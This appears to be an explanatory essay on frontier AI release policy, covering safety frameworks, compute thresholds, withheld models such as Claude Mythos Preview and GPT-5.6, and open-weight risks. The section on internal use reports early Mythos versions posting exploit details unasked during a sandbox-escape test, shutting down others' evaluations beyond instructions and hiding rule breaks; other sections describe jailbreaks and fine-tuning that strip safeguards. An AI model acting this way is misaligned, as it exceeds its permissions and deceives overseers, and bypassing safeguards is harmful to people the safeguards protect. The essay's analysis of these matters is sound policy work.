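The threshold clearly affected what OpenAI did, and obeying it took time and money. It is less clear that OpenAI followed the rule as written. The framework called for a halt to further development until the company had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, and OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On August 18 OpenAI was still planning the update, and smaller-scale training was continuing. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet confirmed the Critical rating,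 and that by the time it did, it had described the safeguards it needed. But it worked out the standard, tested Astra against it and declared that Astra had passed within four weeks of the first warning.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI explains. It dropped that promise on February 24, 2026, when it released a rewritten policy (Anthropic, 2026).

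Anthropic's main reason for changing its policy was that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If Anthropic paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. The older policy partly allowed for it, because Anthropic could lower its requirements if a rival was racing ahead without similar safeguards.

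The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires Anthropic to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which "are not hard commitments", and to report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, but only for models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. A model can cross it by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed (two years of progress in one), probably because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to even more acceleration. If models normally improve as much in a year as they would from nine times the computing power, doubling the speed would mean an 81-fold gain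 (9 × 9) that year.

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a large contribution from AI would not be enough to cross the threshold if the overall rate of progress stayed constant. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its usual speed without AI, but AI tools kept it at its usual speed. AI would have doubled the speed, but the model would not have crossed the threshold.

If a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have an equally capable model. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one is containing the risk, and that its own protections are worse than theirs. Neither promise applies if Anthropic is in a close race with even one careless rival. That may be the most likely situation, and it is when the pressure to cut back on safety is greatest. Anthropic says it would still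 strongly consider pausing in other cases.

Critics objected that the company no longer had a clear point at which it had to stop. Chris Painter of METR told TIME in February 2026 that without such tripwires, danger might build up gradually without setting off an alarm. In November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the dropped commitment. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web's "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO" (November 2026).

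Anthropic's argument is convincing for a pause of several years, which could leave it too far behind to compete while other developers carried on, but it is much weaker for a short pause. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development for several weeks and was still among the leading developers afterwards. Anthropic could have kept a promise to pause for, say, up to three months, which would have given its staff a reason to finish the safeguards on time without much risk of losing its position.

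### Testing gpt-oss before publishing its weights

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models. Ordinary safety tests would not have been enough, because anyone could download and retrain the models. OpenAI's researchers therefore tried to estimate how dangerous a skilled and well-funded attacker could make the larger model (Wallace et al., "Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs", 2025).

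The researchers trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and hacking. For biology, they trained the model on relevant problems and let it search the web. For hacking, they trained it on practice challenges in which a player breaks into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared these versions with other open-weight models and with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had rated below High in both fields.

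Even after this training, gpt-oss generally did worse than o3, so OpenAI concluded that it too was below High. In biology, it scored slightly higher than existing open-weight models on some tests, but on most of them at least one of those models came close. It did not advance what open models could do in hacking. Outside experts reviewed the method, and OpenAI used the results when deciding to publish the weights.

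This was a much better test than asking the finished model dangerous questions and counting its refusals. Its main weakness is that it measured what OpenAI's researchers could achieve in 2025. Somebody may later find a better way to train gpt-oss or connect it to better tools, and OpenAI can't recall it. A cautious developer would therefore want a wider margin below the threshold before publishing weights than before releasing a model it could withdraw from an API. The comparison with other open models also becomes easier to pass over time, because each release raises the baseline for the next.

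### Meta changes its position

Meta was for years the most prominent American supporter of open weights. In a July 2024 essay, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models would be safer as well as better for developers. Meta published the weights of its Llama models under a licence that restricted some uses.

In February 2025 Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, which covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. If a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the listed threats, Meta rates the risk as critical and stops development. If the model would help significantly but not make the attack possible, Meta rates the risk as high and does not release the model until the risk has been reduced. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Meta among eight developers whose policies include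 conditions for halting development.

The word "uniquely" makes Meta's top threshold depend on its competitors. If another company has already published a model that makes the same attack possible, Meta's model may no longer be the unique cause, even though it is just as capable.

In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory, without publishing the weights. The company said it hoped to open later versions.

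Zuckerberg said Meta kept Muse Spark closed for safety, but Meta gave no sign that the model had crossed a threshold in its framework. The framework required Meta to withhold dangerous models and allowed it to withhold safe ones too. Commercial reasons probably mattered as well. Meta had spent billions of dollars on researchers and computers, and its competitors could have used an open model for free.

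### Training compute as a substitute

Regulators often prefer to count the arithmetic operations that went into training a model, known as training compute. A developer can estimate the figure before training begins, and nobody has to agree on what counts as dangerous. For most language models it is roughly

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the weights that each calculation uses, and the tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. With 20 trillion tokens, it takes 1.2 × 10²⁵.

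Only the larger of these training runs would exceed the threshold in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. But the Act does not require developers to get approval before releasing general-purpose models.

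The Act exempts open-source models from some of its paperwork, including technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Their developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, which are generally the largest ones.

Like the old limit on the size of Microsoft's models, a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as training gets more efficient. In its policy, Anthropic gives the example of efficiency tripling each year. At that rate, developers could match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today with only 10²⁵ about two years later. The threshold would then miss models as capable as the ones lawmakers originally wanted to cover.

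Higher thresholds already have this problem. California's AI law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" that most Claude models released that year had used less than this, including some that advanced the frontier. He also said that public estimates of their training compute had usually been too high. Some of the strongest models may therefore fall below California's threshold, and outsiders can't reliably tell which ones. The EU's lower threshold probably still covers many of them, but Kaplan did not say how far below 10²⁶ they were.

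OpenAI uses both kinds of threshold. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* depends on legal compute thresholds, while its Preparedness Framework does not. OpenAI (2026) published the governance document in May to explain how it complies with California and EU laws, and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. A compute threshold works reasonably well for deciding which models a regulator should look at, provided the threshold is low and the regulator can add models below it. But it cannot show whether a particular model is safe to release.

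### Bills that would require approval

Companies write their own frameworks and can rewrite them, as Anthropic did. Members of the US Congress have proposed giving some of that power to the government. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared three major proposals in "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). None had become law by December 4.

Of the three bills, only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

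The difference matters most if the regulator is slow or short of staff. Under an approval rule, a model stays unreleased until the regulator approves it, whereas if the regulator can only block releases, the developer can release the model unless the regulator acts in time. A late order could still take a model off an API, but it could not recall published weights, so an approval rule adds the most protection for open-weight models.

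The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go further than requiring approval. It would outlaw both superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI" (Reason, November 2026). Like the AGI clause, it would require someone to decide when a system had crossed a line that experts define differently, but crossing it would bring criminal penalties instead of the loss of a licence.

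## Models that were withheld, and what followed

Even without such a law, the US government used its powers over exports to force two AI models off the market in June 2026. In the other well-known cases, the developer held the model back. OpenAI took nine months to release GPT-2 in 2019. In 2026 the public waited between two and nine weeks for models with general ability similar to those withheld, although the strongest help with hacking stayed restricted.

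| Model | Restriction began | Public release | Days | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (full size) | February 14, 2019 | November 5, 2019, as open weights | 264 | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7, 2026 | June 9, 2026, in the form of Fable 5 | 63 | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | April 14, 2026 | None announced | – | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 12, 2026 | July 1, 2026 | 19 | US government |
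| GPT-5.6 | June 26, 2026 | July 9, 2026 | 13 | OpenAI, at the government's request |

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 five months before its deal with Microsoft. The model could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs, often well enough to pass for human writing. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It therefore published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion.

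OpenAI planned to release larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and look for misuse after each one. A small model does much the same things as a large one, only less well, so anyone who hoped to misuse GPT-2 would probably try the small version first. OpenAI published a version with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August. Meanwhile, it shared the larger models with a few universities, which studied how convincing the generated text was and whether extremists could use it.

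*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported that OpenAI had found people discussing misuse on public forums but no direct evidence that anyone had misused the model. It also reported a Cornell survey in which readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the previous version, so releasing the full model added little danger. OpenAI's detector could recognise the full model's writing about 95% of the time. By then, two computer scientists from Brown University had trained and published their own copy of the full model, using about $50,000 of computing.

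The delay probably prevented little harm, because no wave of GPT-2 forgeries followed the full release either. OpenAI seems to have overestimated this particular model. But it was not selling GPT-2, so it lost almost nothing by waiting, and the delay gave researchers time to build a detector. OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until gpt-oss in 2025.

### Claude Mythos Preview

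Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it would not offer the model to the general public. The model was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can use to break into software. Its advantage over earlier models was even larger in writing exploits, the programs that use those flaws.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that the model succeeded on 83% of tasks in CyberGym, a test in which an AI has to reproduce a known flaw from a short description. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, succeeded on 67%. The gap was far larger when the models had to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 did this twice in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview did it 181 times.

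Anthropic ran the Firefox test without the browser's sandbox, a barrier that keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer, so the exploits alone could not have taken over an ordinary user's machine. Almost every success also relied on the same two flaws. Outside testers got mixed results. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated company-network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours, but the network had no active defenders. The model failed at a simulated attack on industrial systems and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

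Still, it found real flaws that people had missed for decades. One in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), sets out the terms:

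- Anthropic would provide up to $100 million in free usage, and then charge $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output.
- Partners would use the model to secure their own systems and open-source software, and share what they learned as far as they could.
- Anthropic would report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.
- It would also donate $4 million to groups that support open-source security.

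Anthropic monitored the partners' use for misuse but did not block suspicious requests, so that filters would not hinder legitimate security work. Access may have spread further than Anthropic intended. A headline on the trade site VKTR refers to a report that an unauthorised group accessed Anthropic's "most dangerous AI" within days of its launch.

Anthropic's safety policy did not require any of these restrictions. In a footnote to section 1.2 of the system card, Anthropic wrote that its decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophe from the dangers the policy does cover remained low.

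One of Anthropic's main reasons for withholding the model was its skill at writing exploits. Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and combine those into a complete attack. Anthropic also expected other companies to have similar models soon, and wanted defenders to find and fix flaws first.

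### Fable for the public, Mythos for vetted users

Anthropic had withheld the model voluntarily, so it could decide when to stop. On June 2 it extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a public release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and said its safeguards were now strong enough.

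Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released the same day to its Glasswing partners. Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate AI systems, to Fable 5 to look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flags a request, Anthropic tells the user, and an older, weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In Mythos 5, Anthropic lifted the restrictions on hacking.

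The public waited about 63 days, from April 7 to June 9, for most of the model's abilities, such as programming and scientific research, but Anthropic continued to restrict its hacking abilities. In September it sold Fable 5.1 to the public and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In October it opened a programme in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access.

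Anthropic's change of position between June 2 and June 9 was less sudden than it looks. The company had worked on the safeguards for months and had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before the launch. But the June 2 statement was either out of date when Anthropic published it or implied a higher standard than the company later applied.

The test results were good but not conclusive. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to win rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards for many kinds of forbidden requests. None of them found one, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

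Anthropic had also limited Fable's help with AI research, at first without telling users. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball called this "shockingly hostile", according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic quickly changed the system to tell users when it refused a request or passed one to a weaker model. The hidden limit would have been the hardest kind of withholding to study, because a user who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model was holding back or unable to do better.

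### The US government's order

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, the company cut off all its customers, and announced this the same day in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time.

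News organisations confirmed the main facts. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used national security export controls. *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had told Bloomberg that the department sent the letter.

The letter did not give details of the security concern. Anthropic later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones could find the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its small, cheap Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

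If that is right, the order did little for security, because an attacker could have used one of the other models. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale. But Amazon and the government had the report and could have contradicted a false account of it. Anthropic also said the Commerce Department's AI testing centre agreed that Anthropic's safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

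The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the decision and wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but interrupted ordinary programming work more often. The company had also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and to provide staff and computing power for testing them. The order therefore increased the government's influence over future releases, probably more than it reduced the risk of a cyberattack. It also took Mythos 5 away from the people defending important systems, though they could still use Anthropic's older models.

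Anthropic objected to how the government had acted. It said officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent, fair legal process based on technical facts. It also argued that no developer could release a new model if one narrow jailbreak were enough to have it recalled, since every company's safeguards have such weaknesses.

### GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.6

In April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos, OpenAI took a different approach and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its public model GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests. The new version could also analyse a program for flaws or malicious code without its source code.

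OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) says that a more permissive model needed tighter control over its users. Anyone could still use ordinary GPT-5.4, so OpenAI was mostly withholding permission to use abilities that its public model already had. It planned to verify thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams for the wider programme. All of them would get looser safeguards, and those who passed the strictest checks would get GPT-5.4-Cyber.

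The restriction does not seem to have ended. On May 7 OpenAI began a limited preview of a successor, announced in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). There is no good measure of what GPT-5.4-Cyber achieved. In the announcement, OpenAI credited a different product, Codex Security, with helping to fix more than 3,000 serious flaws, work that began before GPT-5.4-Cyber existed.

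The GPT-5.6 case was closer to the government's order against Anthropic. On June 26, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI announced three GPT-5.6 models but released them only to a small group of partners. The strongest, Sol, was about as good as Mythos Preview on one test of writing exploits, using a third as many output tokens. It found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not combine them into a complete attack by itself, so OpenAI rated it below Critical.

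OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had asked for the limited release and that such a process should not become "the long-term default". DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reported that the government approved around 20 organisations. Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an executive order to set up a voluntary system for companies to show the government powerful models up to 30 days before a wider release. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. That is legally true, but OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's product off the market.

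OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9 (Android Authority, *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here*, 2026), 13 days after the preview began. It had planned to use the preview to see whether its safeguards blocked too much legitimate work. That was enough time to find the most annoying false alarms, but not to repair much software.

### What the delay bought

Project Glasswing is the only one of these cases with detailed figures on flaws found and fixed. In its May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software within weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found and fixed 271 in one version of the browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not say how many flaws the partners had fixed in total.

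More is known about open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and keeps a public count of the results. The May figures come from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and from the security firm VulnCheck. The November figures come from the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
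|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Fixed, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about 3. At that rate, they would need almost four years to fix the 4,458 flaws left in November, even if Anthropic reported no more.

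The figures are rough. They cover all Claude models, not just Mythos Preview, and Anthropic can miss fixes that maintainers release without an announcement. Anthropic also removed many duplicate reports from the November count, according to *About this dashboard* (2026). A flaw counts as fixed once maintainers release a repair, even if many users have not installed it. Still, maintainers had clearly fixed only a small share of the flaws.

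Most of the possible flaws are probably real. Outside firms and Anthropic's staff checked 1,752 that the model had rated as serious, and found that 91% were valid and 62% were as serious as rated. The work slows down once a flaw has been found, because people have to confirm it, write a report, and design and test a fix. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

The 63-day delay was too short for open-source software. Security researchers customarily give maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and Fable 5 came out before that period had ended for any flaw reported after the April announcement. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, but maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 it had reported. If that average covers only the 75 fixed flaws, the true average will be much longer.

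A fix can also help attackers at first, since they can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Anyone who has not installed the update is then in more danger than before. Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Companies that could repair their own software benefited much more, and some of that benefit did not depend on the withheld model. In three weeks, business customers used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws in their own code, over 20 times as many as open-source maintainers had fixed from Anthropic's reports by May. Owning the code and having paid staff to repair it seems to matter more than having the best model to search it.

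The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been fixed, that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. Anthropic has a good reason not to describe flaws that attackers could still use. For each finding that it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint of the details, so that anyone can check the details against it when Anthropic releases them. This prevents Anthropic from inventing findings afterwards, but until it releases the details, nobody outside the company can tell whether a flaw is real or serious.

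No one knows how many attacks the delay prevented, either. A flaw that a maintainer fixed in May might have gone unnoticed for another ten years, or a criminal might have found it in June. The case for the delay is strongest for the large partners, which could use the model for a few weeks before outsiders had anything similar. For open-source projects, the continuing restriction on hacking matters more than the 63-day delay.

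### Safety or business?

As with Meta's closed Muse Spark, safety may not have been the only reason for withholding these models. One possible commercial reason is a shortage of computing power. Mythos Preview cost two and a half times as much to use as Fable 5, which suggests that it was expensive to run, and a company without enough chips might prefer fewer customers. Anthropic limited the use of Fable on its subscription plans because of capacity, but it has not said that it was short of chips for Mythos Preview.

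Vetting customers also makes it harder for a competitor to train its own model on a model's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable look for distillation too. The company describes this as a safety measure, because the copy might have no safeguards, but it also protects the business.

Publicity may also have played a part. Altman called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing", according to a TechCrunch report that Machine Herald (2026) cites. He is a competitor, and within days his company was offering GPT-5.5-Cyber to a limited group. *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure*, in the trade publication ERP Today, called the programme Anthropic's "most concrete enterprise moat" and linked it to the company's plan to go public. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported that organisations spent two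 months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview. Few advertising campaigns generate that much interest. But the model's ability was real, since it led to 271 fixes at Mozilla.

The best evidence of Anthropic's motive is its decision in June to sell the model to everyone and hold back only the dangerous abilities. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model at the same price, so they presumably cost about the same to run and are about equally worth copying. Anthropic would have had little reason to make that choice if its main concern had been computing power or copying. Safety explains it much better. Commercial reasons could still have affected the timing, because the version Anthropic considered safe enough to release was also the cheaper one.

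### Use inside the laboratories

A model withheld from the public may already be in use inside the company that made it. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, six weeks before the announcement and on the same day the company dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic was worried enough to test the model's behaviour for 24 hours first, which it had not done for any earlier model before internal use. Staff came to use the model widely, and often gave it more freedom and less supervision than earlier models.

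Early versions of the model sometimes misbehaved. In one test, a researcher asked the model to try to escape from a secured computer and send a message. It succeeded, but it also posted details of its exploit on several public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. Another early version shut down other people's evaluations when a researcher had asked it to stop only one. In rare cases, the model broke a rule and then tried to hide it. Anthropic found no clear cases of such concealment in the final version.

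Withholding a model from customers does not prevent accidents of this kind, which can affect outsiders, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A developer that withholds a model because of its hacking ability therefore needs strong controls on how its own staff use it, starting well before any public announcement.

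## Does withholding weights make people safer?

Anthropic and OpenAI could tighten or relax access to their hacking models because they still had the weights. A developer that publishes the weights gives up that choice. Whether withholding the weights makes people safer depends largely on how far the model is ahead of those anyone can already download.

### A release cannot be undone

If users discover a dangerous ability in a model behind an API, the developer can block it the same day. Once the weights are public, the developer can ask websites to stop hosting them, but people can keep their copies and pass them on. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, warn that releasing weights has no "undo" function, and note that people sometimes keep discovering new abilities for many months after a model's release.

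Publishing a safer version later does not help much. People usually install software updates because the updates protect them. But a safety update to an AI model often stops the model from doing something the old version would do, so anyone who wants to misuse it has a good reason not to install the update.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly argued that releasing a model's weights is irreversible. Supporters of open models reply that this permanence is the models' main strength, because no company can control who uses them, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Users of closed models can lose access, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026 when the US government's order took Fable 5 away from them. Scientists also need a model that stays the same to repeat an experiment, and developers regularly retire closed models.

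Closed weights can also leak, so withholding them is reversible only while the developer's security holds. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and somebody leaked them within about a week.

These benefits of permanence are real, but a developer that publishes too early cannot correct the mistake, while one that waits loses some months of benefit and can still publish. Waiting makes most sense when the developer expects to learn something important soon. Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its GLM models, used a delay this way in 2026. It let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI wrote with the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia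 AI, describes the process.

### How long safeguards last

A closed model has several safeguards, including filters, monitoring and the power to close accounts. Downloaded weights keep only the safeguards that the developer trained into them, and research since 2023 suggests that these are weak.

Tse and colleagues review evidence that a small amount of harmful training data can undo a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, and that users can weaken it by accident when they fine-tune on harmless data. Methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model often only suppress it, and researchers have recovered the knowledge with very little extra training. Removing safeguards also increases dangerous ability more in larger models, so a large model that behaves well in ordinary tests may have more hidden dangerous ability than a small one.

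The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found much the same in practice when it tested the hacking ability of two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that safeguards barely hindered the testing. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but the testers easily got round the refusals.

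The most durable protection so far is to remove dangerous documents from the training data. The model then never learns the material, whereas refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model and discourages it from answering. In recent studies, models trained on filtered data were far more resistant to retraining and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But a user can still supply the missing information, for example by connecting the model to a search tool.

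Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for hacking. Thinking Machines, an AI company that released two open-weight models in 2026, suggests a reason in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). Much biological knowledge consists of particular experimental findings, which a model learns from particular documents and cannot easily work out for itself. Hacking relies more on general programming skill, which a developer could hardly filter out and still have a model worth using.

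The best reply to this is that closed models' safeguards also fail. People jailbreak them, and customers who can fine-tune a closed model through an API can sometimes override its refusals. But a closed model's developer can impose new safeguards after a failure. Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 after Amazon's researchers found a way round its safeguards. Z.AI could train a similar classifier for GLM-5.2, but it could not make people running their own copies of the model use it.

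Open weights can also weaken the safeguards on closed models. In 2023 researchers used open models to generate strings of text that defeated safety training, and the same strings worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Seger and colleagues count this as a danger of openness. Thinking Machines cites the same research as a benefit, because scientists needed open weights to find out how shallow refusals are. Both are right, but scientists can do most of this research on models well behind the frontier.

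### Marginal risk

Removable safeguards are a problem only if the model lets people do something they could not already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing this marginal risk and applies them to software flaws. The table updates that case and adds a biological one.

| Step | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Making a known biological weapon |
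|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the threat and the people behind it | Criminals with moderate skill use a downloaded model to attack companies | A small group with some laboratory training uses one as an adviser |
| 2. Estimate the risk without open models | High, since attackers have had automated tools for years | Low but serious, since much of the information is public and the practical work is hard |
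| 3. List the existing defences | Layers of security, rewards for reporting flaws, software updates | Control of dangerous materials, checks on orders for DNA, public health systems |
| 4. Look for evidence that open models add risk | None in early 2024; strong test results by 2026 | Two early studies found no significant advantage over the internet; later models are much better |
| 5. Ask how easily society could defend itself | Fairly easily for large companies, less so for software that volunteers maintain | Slowly, though better checks on DNA orders would help |
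| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders have equally good tools and use them | Practical skill remains the main obstacle |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024 that open models added little cybersecurity risk. They knew of no attacker who had successfully used one to automate the search for software flaws. But they also assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, and Claude Mythos Preview has since put that assumption in doubt.

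By July 2026, open models had become capable attackers in tests. AISI ran GLM-5.2 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, at an estimated cost of $46 a run compared with $85 for Opus 4.5. On shorter tasks it matched the later Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, so these results overstate what the model could do to a well-protected company.

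The six steps now give different answers for different models. Publishing the weights of another model as good as GLM-5.2 would add little risk, because attackers can already download GLM-5.2. Publishing Mythos Preview's weights in April 2026 would have added a lot, because it was far better at writing exploits than Opus 4.6, and no open model was known to be better than Opus 4.6.

The biological case is harder to judge. The two early studies compared people using a language model with people using only the internet, and Kapoor and colleagues added that information might not be the main obstacle. Models have improved a lot since then. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), they now outperform experts with PhDs at writing laboratory protocols and working out why experiments fail. AISI also found that they beat its expert baseline by up to 60% on open-ended questions in biology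 and chemistry.

Even with a model that answers test questions well, a novice would still have to do the physical work of making a weapon. The earlier results were reassuring because that work is difficult, but help with failed experiments can make it easier. Publishing a model as capable in biology as today's best closed ones would probably add more risk than it would have in 2024, though nobody has shown how much more.

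Thinking Machines applied a similar test before it released the Inkling models. Its staff and four outside organisations compared them with other open-weight models, and the company trained versions that complied with harmful requests. These versions gave no new help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company therefore concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk, which seems reasonable for a model behind the frontier.

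The test can count against openness. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk from open image generators, because people can adapt them to make sexual pictures of a particular person and run them on an ordinary laptop. They also warned that their method does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot account for unforeseen dangers.

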